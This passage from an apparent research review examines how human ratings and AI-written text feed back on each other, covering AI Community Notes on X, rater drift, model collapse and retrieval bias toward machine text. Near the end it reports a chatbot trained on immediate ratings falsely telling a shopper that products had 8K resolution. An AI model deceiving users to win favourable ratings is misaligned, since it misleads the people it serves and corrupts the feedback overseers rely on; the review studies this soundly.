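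Early deletion could make such errors last. Suppose the first few raters dislike a sound note for reasons that later raters would not share. The system deletes the note and adds it to the list of recent failures, which may lead the filter to block similar drafts. Miller and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the deletion model separate counts for raters on each side and in the middle. They do not report how often it deletes notes that would have succeeded.

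In the same four weeks, the Community Writer produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those displayed, while using 22 per cent of the ratings. It needed about a quarter as many ratings per displayed note as all other writers combined.

| Link in the loop | What X has documented | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Notes affect ratings | Volunteers rate the notes, which carry a label saying that AI wrote them | Whether reading many AI notes changes what raters expect |
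| Ratings affect the models | X trained the models that choose posts, write, filter and delete on Community Notes data | How much this training changed the notes, and how often X repeats it |
| Notes enter the pool | A filter reads the writer's own recent notes, and the model that chooses posts learns from displayed notes by any author | How much of CN Grok's training data came from AI writers |

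The share in the last row could be tiny or large, depending on which notes X uses to train CN Grok. By late March 2026, AI writers had produced 31,464 notes, little more than 1 per cent of the 2.75 million that people and AI had written by the start of June. If X trains CN Grok on the whole archive, its own notes can hardly matter yet. But if X trained it only on notes displayed in June, about half of its training examples would be the Community Writer's notes.

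The effect of the training is also uncertain, because Miller and colleagues do not compare CN Grok's notes with those of ordinary Grok. They probably could, since the system was allowed to submit a note from each version on a random tenth of posts if both notes passed the filters.

### Which notes do raters prefer?

The first large comparison, the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, covers every note from September 2025 to March 2026 and reports that X displayed 18.0 per cent of AI notes and 8.9 per cent of human ones. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between February and early May 2026.

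Li and Bakker found the opposite when they ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.1 per cent of the AI notes and 18.0 per cent of the human ones.

| Comparison | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute, all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues, all notes | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker, same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
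| Li and Bakker, same posts and same raters | 2.4% | 1.9% |

Much of the contradiction comes from differences in which posts get notes. X offers AI writers posts that users have already flagged as possibly misleading, while people write about whatever they like, including obscure posts that attract few raters. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, human notes succeeded about twice as often as human notes in general. People can also write notes arguing that a post is not misleading, but X never displays these notes. They made up 17.6 per cent of the human notes in R Street's data, and excluding them raises the human success rate from 8.9 to about 10.8 per cent.

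On the shared posts, AI notes suffered from arriving late. Where a post had both kinds, people had written 66 per cent of their notes before the AI note appeared. The typical AI note collected 22 ratings and the typical human note 51. This affects the score because of the penalty on large values. If n raters each rate a note d points higher than the other terms predict, the program estimates a note term of

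nd / (n + λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With d = 0.5 and λ = 5 (invented values), 15 ratings give 0.38 and 50 ratings give 0.45. X would display only the second note, although raters liked both equally.

Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then scored slightly higher on average, at 0.21 against 0.18. The share of notes that would have been displayed fell to about 2 per cent for both kinds, because so few ratings were left, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

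Individual ratings show the same pattern in more detail. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the middle and on the left scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but the estimated advantage among raters on the right was only about 0.01. These results cover only one AI writer, built from GPT-5-mini and Grok, and raters could see which notes were AI-written. Even so, the ratings are better evidence of the quality of the writing than the overall success rates.

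AI writers have since lost much of their timing disadvantage. X now offers the more successful ones a larger feed that requires weaker signs of user interest, so posts reach them sooner. When the Community Writer and somebody else both wrote a note that survived on the same post, the Community Writer was first 60 per cent of the time. But the larger feeds also contain more posts that need no note. In June, X displayed a note from the Community Writer on roughly one in ten of the posts that the Community Writer wrote about. The Community Writer wrote 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of displayed ones, which implies a success rate about 1.6 times everybody else's, compared with the twofold gap that R Street found.

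### Notes that people help to revise

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which create a small feedback loop on a single post. Grok drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may write a new version. De and colleagues collected all 19,146 versions written up to early May, covering 10,600 posts. Only 1.8 per cent of the versions became visible. Even if each of those was on a different post, no more than about 3 per cent of the posts displayed a collaborative note.

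The revisions seemed to help. Final versions scored higher than first drafts on average, and notes that went through more versions gained more, though the scores of most fell as well as rose between versions. Suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim were among those linked to the largest gains. Grok adopted 37.7 per cent of suggestions that criticised a source and 1.2 per cent of those that expressed a moral judgement.

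Part of this gain may be due to chance in the early ratings. Grok is more likely to rewrite a note that raters have rejected, and some notes get poor ratings because their first few raters happened to be harsh. A rewrite of such a note would tend to score higher even if it were no better. Low-scoring drafts improved most, which fits this explanation but also the simpler one that bad drafts have more room to improve. Researchers could test this by showing the revised note to some raters and the unrevised one to others.

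A shortage of raters explains much of the low success rate. The typical collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, and a note needs about ten ratings to be displayed. Only 41 per cent of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second. These notes may also deal with harder cases, since 76.5 per cent of the posts had no other note.

The participants were also unrepresentative of Community Notes raters. They had rated 936 notes each on average, compared with 252 for raters of other notes, and were more politically polarised. Suggestions from raters with extreme political positions were associated with smaller improvements. A model that learned from these suggestions would depend on a small group of highly experienced raters.

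### Helpful or accurate?

A note can win approval from both sides and still be wrong. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond the Crowd* that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. One of the health notes they examined answered a claim that 90 per cent of vaccinated people had an irreversible heart condition. Raters found the note helpful, but the page it cited was about heart disease in general and did not mention COVID-19 vaccines.

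In a 2025 preprint, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to check 634 notes that raters had found helpful. It assessed whether each note's sources were relevant and whether the note represented them correctly. About 11 per cent failed on relevance and another 14 per cent on correctness. Two experts reviewed the 89 notes that failed on correctness and sorted the errors into claims the source did not support, misreadings and overgeneralisations.

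These results show that raters miss faults in sourcing, but they do not show that fluency is the reason. To test that, Wu and colleagues would have needed to vary a note's style while keeping its content the same, which they did not do. Raters may not have opened the links. The ratings were still informative, since 75 per cent of the notes that raters approved passed both checks, compared with 44 per cent of an equal number that they rejected.

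A note can be accurate even if its sources don't support it. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) cites an earlier study in which medical professionals judged 97 per cent of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. That study measured accuracy, whereas Wu and colleagues checked whether the sources supported the notes. Both results come from notes written before X admitted AI writers, so they are better evidence about the raters than about the AI notes those raters now judge.

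Raters can attach reasons to their ratings, and in Li and Bakker's data these reasons provide some evidence that the advantage of AI notes lay in sourcing and tone rather than in fewer perceived errors. Raters praised the sources of AI notes more often than those of human notes (58 versus 51 per cent of favourable ratings) and less often called AI notes argumentative or biased. Among less favourable ratings, the share that called a note incorrect was about the same for both kinds, at 24 and 23 per cent.

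The better sourcing was at least partly real. The websites that AI notes cited scored higher for factual reporting on Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news sources. The AI notes were harder to read, at about a tenth-grade level versus seventh-grade for human notes, so ease of reading can't explain why people preferred them.

The most common complaint about AI notes was that they weren't needed. R Street found this reason in 50.6 per cent of "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, and describes notes that fact-checked jokes or corrected irrelevant details. Literal accuracy is a poor guide to whether such notes are helpful, so human ratings can teach a model something that a fact-checking program would miss.

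Raters also stop some obvious errors. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), volunteers voted down AI notes that did not recognise Donald Trump as the current president. They also never approved an AI note that wrongly dated MSNBC's video of a Boston protest to 2017. A screenshot of that note spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which he later deleted.

Errors that raters consistently miss are harder to stop, because CN Grok and the main filter both learn from raters' approval. For example, Wu and colleagues found that about a quarter of approved health notes were weakly supported. The screenshot filter could catch some of these notes, but it examines only posts with images or video.

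### Human writers and raters

AI writers' share of displayed notes has grown faster than expected. In *Briefing*, Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) put it at about 23 per cent in early February and predicted that it would pass half by December. It passed half in May, when eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of displayed notes in the first three weeks of the month, according to Indicator, a publication on digital deception that Silverman and Mantzarlis run.

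The AI share of notes can grow without people writing less. R Street found that people wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, while AI output rose from 93 to more than 8,000. X's own figures for June imply that contributors other than the Community Writer still proposed about 58,000 notes in four weeks, though some of these came from other AI writers. People and AI also often write notes on different posts. Of the posts with a displayed note in June, 42 per cent had no human note at all and 30 per cent had no AI note.

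Miller and colleagues infer from the first of these figures that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. Some may have done so, which would be a form of displacement, though harmless if the AI note was good. On other posts, nobody would have written a note anyway.

The number of human notes that reach the public has probably fallen. X displayed 86 per cent more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier, before AI writers started. If the Community Writer still wrote 52 per cent of displayed notes, as it did in June, all other writers together had 89 notes displayed for every 100 displayed a year earlier. The human figure would be lower, because some of those 89 came from other AI writers.

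The system was already declining before AI writers arrived, so they can't be the only cause of the decline. The share of notes that raters found helpful fell from 13.1 per cent in March 2024 to 8.2 per cent in May 2025, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 40 per cent of people who wrote their first note in late 2023 were still writing a year later, compared with 34 per cent of those who started in early 2024. Both groups reached the one-year mark before, or very close to, September 2025.

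If people write notes to see them displayed, losing places to AI-written notes should discourage them. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested part of this by comparing newcomers whose first note just reached the 0.4 threshold for display with those whose first note just missed it. The two groups should otherwise be much alike. It was unclear whether having a note displayed made newcomers more likely to write again. Display may therefore matter less to volunteers than expected, though the study did not examine how they feel about competing with AI.

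The chatbot Grok also competes with Community Notes, answering users who tag it under a post to ask whether something is true. In a working paper covered by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the expected trend in the three months after Grok's introduction. They calculated that trend from only three months of earlier data, so other changes at X could have produced the same result.

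*Fact-check?* (2026) studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about, and 84.4 per cent of them had no Community Note. This could mean that the two services cover different posts, or that people who would once have written a note now ask Grok instead. Grok typically answered within a minute, which leaves little time for a volunteer to write a note first.

Raters may be scarcer than writers. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, the volume of ratings on X had stayed roughly flat for two years. In June 2026, 54 per cent of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings. In R Street's data, AI writers used fewer ratings per displayed note than people did, 304 compared with 908. But volunteers also submitted 277,282 ratings marking AI-written notes as unnecessary, which R Street estimates took about 6,900 hours.

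### Has the system drifted?

No published study appears to have followed AI-written notes through repeated rounds of rating and retraining while also checking their accuracy. According to R Street's monthly figures, X displayed between 17.5 and 20.2 per cent of AI notes from October 2025 to February 2026, so approval did not climb steadily, as it might under drift. But the writers and the posts kept changing, and approval doesn't measure accuracy. Miller and colleagues froze the Community Writer's code and models during their four weeks of measurements, which made their description precise but meant they could not observe changes between versions.

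The closest thing to a measurement of drift comes from human raters, years before AI writers joined. In September 2022, X began scoring volunteers by how often their ratings matched a note's eventual status. Newcomers needed a minimum score before they could write notes, so anyone who wanted to write had a reason to predict each note's status and rate it to match.

Alimohammadi and colleagues reconstructed the rater factors before and after the change. The share of raters in the smaller political camp fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their political alignment with a note and their rating of it fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

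This fits the idea that people adjusted their ratings to agree with the expected result. However, Elon Musk took over the company in October 2022 and X soon opened the program to many more people, so the new rule was not the only change. To account for newcomers, Alimohammadi and colleagues compared existing raters with people who joined after the rule took effect, and found a somewhat larger shift among the existing raters. This makes it less likely that newcomers alone explain the shift, but existing raters may also have reacted differently to the takeover.

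If the rule still works as they describe, it could also strengthen the current loop. Raters who notice that AI notes usually succeed would have a reason to approve of them regardless of their merits. Those ratings would then train the next version of the writer. Nobody has tested whether raters behave this way.

X's public archive would allow a more direct test. Specialists could take a random sample of displayed notes from each month since September 2025, check each note against its sources without knowing who wrote the note, and compare the trend in accuracy with the trend in scores.

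## What happens to the shared pool of text

On X, every AI-written Community Note carries a label, so anyone can count them. Most language models draw on a much larger pool, the web, where machine-written text usually has no label. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) ran a detector on the pages that ChatGPT cited in its answers to about a thousand questions. It classified 38.9 per cent of them as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7 per cent in June. Detectors make mistakes, but a lot of machine-written text is clearly entering the pool. It is harder to show that this makes the pool narrower or less accurate, or that ratings contribute much to it.

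### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them back, and then learn them again, until a population settles on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly shift. They explored the idea with a mathematical model and a simulation, then looked for signs of it in real chats.

In the mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown number, such as the share of a hotel's guests who fall ill. In every round, each person gets a new, imprecise measurement and reports an overall belief to an AI, which combines the reports and announces the result. People treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it includes their own reports. They therefore count some evidence twice and report more confidence in the next round, and the AI passes that confidence back to them.

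Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own belief. Each trip from the N − 1 people to the AI and back multiplies the total weight of a piece of evidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If the product is 0.9, the echoes fade (0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on), and new measurements eventually bring everyone to the true value. If it is 1.1, the echoes grow, and the earliest measurements, which have echoed longest, outweigh all later ones. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of settling on the true value. They consider a product above 1 fairly easy to reach, because with 100 people the weights need to be only slightly above 0.1.

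The theorem does not show how far from the truth the group ends up. The measurements have no systematic error, so in a large group the early mistakes would mostly cancel out and the final belief could be nearly right. An AI that averaged 100 people's beliefs would give each belief a weight of only 0.01, and the product would exceed 1 only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust probably shrinks as groups grow. They add that fact-checking and the AI's abilities, which their model leaves out, would work against lock-in.

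In the simulation, copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert who read all the opinions and announced a combined view, and the simulated people then revised their own. None of them could look anything up. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. In a run about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps, with an overall average of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ended near 0.9. An expert who only averaged opinions would have kept the average near 0.5, so the language model must have contributed something, perhaps its own leaning on the subject or a tendency to restate opinions more strongly.

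### Real chats and new GPT versions

The real chats came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a public website over about a year. The researchers extracted the ideas in the conversations and arranged them in a tree, from general to specific. They measured how widely the ideas in users' messages were spread across the tree, focusing on ideas about morality, politics and religion.

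Over the year, the variety of these ideas fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5, so there was no general decline. The better evidence comes from the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. At all three switches that Qiu and colleagues could examine, the trend in variety turned downward. Most influences on a website's users change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend on the day of a switch suggests that the new version caused it. For one of the three switches, though, the result depended on how the researchers measured variety.

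They also compared some of the heaviest users with themselves before and after the updates, allowing for language, message length and other differences. Variety was lower after the updates on all six measures, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. The difference on the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

A new version could cause such drops without feeding anyone's beliefs back to them. It might decline more political questions, for example, or answer so fully that people ask fewer follow-up questions. Either change would alter what users type from the day of the switch, even if OpenAI had not trained the new version on any recent human text. Qiu and colleagues write that they are not yet certain why the drops occur.

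The mix of users may also have changed. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 people and found that people's ways of writing to the chatbot formed early and then stabilised, although some patterns responded to new model versions. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) also found that WildChat users kept their habits. If individuals change so little, a drop in the overall variety of messages may mean that different people were using the site. GPT-4 was unavailable there from July to November, which could have driven some GPT-4 users away for good.

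Qiu and colleagues suggest that specialised work may also have moved between GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5. They removed 97,809 conversations that mostly looked like automated traffic, but some automated traffic may have remained. Comparing heavy users with themselves guards against many of these problems, and it produced the weakest results. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reports that WildChat users differ from those of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, so even a real effect might not apply to chatbot users in general.

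A chatbot company could test the hypothesis properly by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether they were trained on recent chats. It could then assign users to them at random and compare the variety of what the two groups write over several months. To find out whether ratings were responsible, it would need a third version trained on the chats but not the ratings.

### Model collapse with and without ratings

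A pool can also lose variety without human ratings. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rarer parts of the original data and eventually produce text that no longer resembles it. Researchers call this model collapse.

Druck and Smith use a die to explain how rare statements disappear. Someone rolls a fair die ten times, then makes a new die whose probabilities match those ten rolls. If no 2 came up, the new die can never roll a 2. The chance that at least one number is missing after ten rolls is about 73 per cent. If the process is repeated, each new die can lose more numbers but never regain any. A model that learns from a sample of its predecessor's text loses rare statements in the same way. If one summary in a hundred mentions food poisoning, a random sample of 100 summaries will not mention it 37 per cent of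 the time. Models also fit their training data imperfectly, which adds errors.

Recycling summaries without ratings does not consistently favour any style, at least when chance is the only cause of change. Suppose again that a model writes agreeable and plain summaries equally often, and that the next model learns from 1,000 of them picked at random. The agreeable share will typically move by about 1.6 percentage points, and it is as likely to fall as to rise. If raters with a 60 per cent preference for the agreeable style pick the summaries instead, the share rises by about five points, and the next round pushes it up again. With only ten summaries per round, chance moves the share by about 16 points and can easily outweigh the raters' effect. With 100,000, chance moves it by less than a fifth of a point, while the raters' effect stays the same.

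Keeping old text protects better against model collapse than against the effects of ratings. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models can avoid collapse if developers add machine-written text to the original data instead of replacing that data, according to a summary in *Technohybridism* (2026). In the earlier worked example, keeping all the old text greatly slowed the spread of the agreeable style, but did not stop it.

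Raters who can recognise a false or garbled text can keep it out of the next round, which random sampling can't do. *Technohybridism* points out that people can also change a community's language without any retraining, by choosing which machine-written text to keep.

### Search engines that favour machine-written text

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, so a text can influence later outputs as soon as a search engine finds it. Dai and colleagues reported that several retrievers (programs that rank documents for a search) ranked machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced this result in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. On a set of scientific claims, one retriever ranked a relevant machine-written passage first for 31.7 per cent of searches and a relevant human-written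 one first for 20 per cent.

They then tested retrievers earlier in their training and found no consistent bias. One retriever, Contriever, at first favoured the human versions of the scientific passages by 27.7 to 22.7 per cent. After training on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages labelled as relevant, it favoured the machine versions by 31 to 24 per cent.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found the same pattern more widely in a test of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on every dataset, although some of the differences could be due to chance. The other eight gave mixed results, and four of them favoured human text on most datasets.

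Relevance labels are similar to ratings, so this is some evidence that human judgements can shift a pool toward machine-written text. The shift need not come from a preference for such text, because MS MARCO dates from 2016, long before modern chatbots. Huang and colleagues think the passages labelled relevant happened to share features with machine-written text, such as fluency.

That explanation is incomplete. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) had already linked the bias to how predictable a passage is to a language model, a measure of fluency. But in Huang and colleagues' data, predictability explained only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in retrievers' scores, and Xion and Nejdl found that it matched relevance barely better than chance.

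### Document stores that fill with their own answers

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, simulated a system whose answers are added to the store of documents it searches. In each of ten rounds, five language models answered 800 factual questions using the documents they found, and the researchers added the answers to the store. By the end, human-written text made up less than 10 per cent of the top 50 search results. That figure partly reflects the design, since ten rounds produced about 50 machine-written texts for every question, enough to fill the top 50.

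The models' answers stayed about equally accurate, but on two of the four sets of questions, the chance of finding a correct answer among the top five results fell by about a fifth between the first round and the last. The models' answers filled the results whether they were right or wrong, and few questions changed from wrong to right after the early rounds. Someone who monitored only the accuracy of the answers would have missed that corrections had become harder to find.

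Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and gradually added 20 machine-written pages to each set. The machine-written pages made up 67 per cent of the final pool and about 80 per cent of the top ten results, while the accuracy of the answers stayed close to 70 per cent. These pages may have ranked well partly on merit, because 67 per cent of them were correct, compared with 52 per cent of the originals. When the researchers added deliberately misleading pages instead, a ranker built on a language model kept nearly all of them out of the top ten. With a standard keyword search, they took up 19 per cent of the top ten, well below their share of the pool.

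Druck and Smith, of the company Graphite Growth, studied questions with many reasonable answers, such as who the best streamers are on the video site Twitch. A model answered a question ten times from a set of web pages. They expanded one answer into an article, added it to the sources, and repeated the process. They counted a simulation as collapsed when all ten answers named the same people or products or, for questions without such a list, said essentially the same thing. By the end, 79.6 per cent of 1,528 simulations had collapsed. Collapse remained common even when the original pages stayed available and competed with the new articles in a search.

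The models cited their own articles more often than the articles' share of the sources would predict, even after Druck and Smith allowed for quality. Yang, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Model Autophagy Analysis to Explicate Self-consumption within Human-AI Interactions*, had similarly found that older models such as GPT-4 overrated their own answers and underrated people's. However, Druck and Smith added no new human-written pages during their simulations, whereas on the real web people keep publishing, and a page based on one chatbot answer competes with many others.

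### How alike is machine-written text?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models gave strikingly similar answers to real users' open-ended requests, whether one model answered repeatedly or different models answered. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined three of its main results. The original paper had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, but any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whoever wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same request, though some remains. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

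Peer review provides evidence from text that people use. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference. A detector had classified 21 per cent of the reviews as fully AI-written. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, pairs of reviews of different papers averaged 0.486 if both were in this AI-written group and 0.467 if neither was.

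This gap is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random pair of AI-written reviews would be more alike than a random pair from the comparison group about 58 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The result is statistically significant largely because there are so many pairs. The true gap could be larger, since the comparison group included reviews that people wrote with AI help. It could be smaller, because a detector is more likely to pick out reviews with typical AI phrasing, and those will resemble one another.

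The gap was much wider when Baumann and colleagues generated their own AI reviews of 60 of the papers. They used the same reviewing program each time, whereas the real reviews were probably written using various models and instructions. When Claude was the reviewer, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in reviews of 21.7 per cent of the papers, while no phrase in the real reviews recurred in more than 1 per cent.

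Hotel reviews show a similar pattern. Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026), in *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, took 56,593 Tripadvisor reviews written before 2013 and had GPT-4o-mini polish each one. They also had it write new reviews from only the guests' ratings and facts about the hotel. In both sets, the reviews were more alike than the originals and slightly more positive.

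| Average similarity between texts | Written by people | Written or polished by AI |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR reviews in actual use | 0.467 (some with AI help) | 0.486 |
| ICLR papers, simulated AI reviewers | 0.470 | 0.553 (Claude), 0.646 (GPT-5.1) |
| Hotel reviews | 0.47 | 0.51 (polished), 0.57 (from ratings and hotel facts) |

Only the figures within a row are comparable, because the hotel study used a different program to measure similarity.

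Ziv and colleagues then trained a recommender to predict how many stars a guest would give a hotel. Its typical error was 1.154 stars without any review text, 1.014 with the original reviews and 1.029 with the polished ones. Polishing removed only about a tenth of the benefit of having reviews. The loss might be larger in practice, because the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini each guest's ratings for things like cleanliness and service, which may have put useful information into the polished text. They trained the recommender only once for each type of text, so the experiment can't show whether the losses would build up if its recommendations influenced later reviews.

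### Ratings or shared models

On present evidence, the widespread use of a few similar models explains more of the lost variety than ongoing ratings do. The document stores filled with similar answers even though nobody rated anything, and the AI reviewers repeated themselves without learning from anyone's reaction. On Tripadvisor, reviews became fewer and more similar after summaries appeared, but outsiders don't know whether ratings train the model that writes them. Ferbach and colleagues' result that repeated selection by raters removes variety has not yet been tested on a real pool of text.

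Ratings may have had their effect earlier, when developers trained the chatbots on them before release. The training experiments showed that this can make a model's answers more alike, and people who use the model then add those similar answers to the pool. The studies of peer review and hotel reviews tested only finished models, so they can't separate this influence from other causes of similarity. Running the document-store simulations with versions of a model from before and after its training on ratings would show how much that training adds to the similarity.

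Repeated simulations can also help separate the effect of ratings from chance. When Druck and Smith ran the question about Twitch streamers nine times, different streamers survived in each run, much as different songs became hits in the separate worlds of Salganik and colleagues' music experiment. Chance would produce this variation, whereas ratings that favoured one kind of answer would push every run the same way. A model's own biases can also do that, so a shared direction would not prove that ratings were responsible. To test for the effect of ratings, researchers could train copies of one model on the choices of different groups of raters, let each copy fill a separate pool, and check whether the pools differ in the ways the raters did.

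## Remedies at each step of the loop

A site can act against drift before people rate, while they rate, when it uses their ratings, during training, or when it adds text to the pool. A remedy at one step rarely repairs damage from an earlier one. If reading a summary led a guest to leave the dirty bathroom out of a review, no later calculation can recover that detail.

### Before people rate

The simplest precaution is to collect the rating before showing the summary. A hotel site could email guests a review form at checkout that doesn't include the summary. This is easy to do, but most guests will have read the summary when they booked weeks earlier. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, an AI system's bias carried over into answers people gave before seeing its next judgement, so leaving the summary off the form probably removes only part of its influence.

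A site can also put the summary below the reviews. In the experiment with cameras and dog leashes, Wang and colleagues found that a summary had much less effect when people read it after the reviews. Reviews also changed attitudes more often than summaries did. When the two conflicted, 46 per cent of attitude ratings stayed the same after participants read the summary, compared with 23 per cent after they read the reviews.

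Putting the summary last is inconvenient for people who use it to avoid reading dozens of reviews. Shoppers need something short while narrowing down their options, and turn to individual reviews later. A site could therefore show the summary in its list of hotels but put it last on each hotel's page.

Labelling summaries as AI-written looks less promising. Wang and colleagues doubt it would help, because their participants already distrusted the summaries and were swayed anyway. They did not test a label, but in the experiments on flattering advice, a label lowered people's trust without reducing the effect on their judgement. On the car-sales site, the label hurt balanced summaries far more than one-sided ones.

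### While people rate

Raters miss errors partly because checking takes effort. Wang and colleagues suggest linking each claim in a summary to the reviews behind it, as Google already does in its AI overviews. But if the claim "spotless" links only to reviews that praise the cleaning, the reader will be more convinced without learning anything more. It would be more useful to link to every review that mentions hygiene and show how many are positive and negative.

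They also suggest letting guests and sellers challenge a misleading claim. Hotels would probably use this to challenge accurate complaints, so somebody would have to check each challenge against the reviews. No published study has tested either idea in a loop of this kind, and many raters may never open a link.

Another way to get better ratings is to ask for them after the rater has seen the consequences of the advice, as Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *RLHS*. When people rate advice immediately, they partly guess how things will turn out, and the advice influences the guess. A chatbot can get a high rating by making its user too optimistic. Real consequences are slow to arrive and could hurt people, so the researchers used a language model to simulate them. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot promised, so false promises no longer raise the rating, even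 if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate.

In the main test, a chatbot advised shoppers choosing among three products. The chatbot knew each product's features, but the shoppers had to ask. During training, a larger language model played the shoppers. When it rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose but the shoppers' actual benefit fell below zero, so on average they would have done better by buying nothing. One chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a shopper who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when none did, while a chatbot trained with hindsight told the shopper the truth.

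Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with the finished chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. The result is strong evidence about the finished chatbots, but neither was trained on human ratings or retrained on the participants' reactions. Shoppers who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they couldn't tell in hindsight whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good product.

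A hotel site wouldn't need a simulation, because its guests experience the consequences and it could ask them after each stay whether the summary had given an accurate picture. The answers would arrive weeks or months after the guest read the summary, by which time the site may have replaced it. They would also be weak evidence about rare dangers. If 2 per cent of guests fall ill, the other 98 per cent may well agree that the hotel was "spotless", so the site would need to read the worst answers as well as average the full set.

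### Correcting for what people saw

The ratings that a site receives are an uneven sample, because the site decides who sees which summary. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each rating by the chance that the system would observe it. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought the method to recommenders from survey sampling and medical statistics. The estimate is

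average rating = (1/N) × sum of (observed rating / chance of observing it),

where N counts all the ratings that people could have given, including the missing ones.

Suppose a site has 1,000 readers and shows a plain summary mostly to business travellers, who tend to like it. Everyone who sees the summary votes.

| | Holidaymakers | Business travellers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
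| Chance of seeing the summary | 10% | 50% | |
| Saw it | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Approved | 20 | 200 | 220 |
| Weight of each vote | 10 | 2 | |
| Weighted approvals | 200 | 400 | 600 |

The raw approval rate is 220 out of 300, or 73 per cent. The weighted rate is 600 out of 1,000, or 60 per cent, which is what the site would find if it showed the summary to everyone.

Weighting the votes makes the estimate noisier. If three more holidaymakers happened to approve, the result would rise by three percentage points. If only 1 per cent of holidaymakers saw the summary, each of their votes would count a hundred times, and one person could move the result by ten points. If no holidaymakers could see it, weighting would not help, because there would be no votes to multiply.

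Ignoring the fact that people choose which items to rate can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Schnabel and colleagues built two flawed predictors of film ratings. One mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and the other mistook the same number of four-star films for five-star ones. The first had the larger average error, 0.102 stars against 0.026. But people rarely rate films they dislike, so the first predictor's mistakes hardly appeared in the data, and an unweighted test gave errors of 0.011 and 0.173. Weighting the ratings to correct for this recovered the true errors almost exactly.

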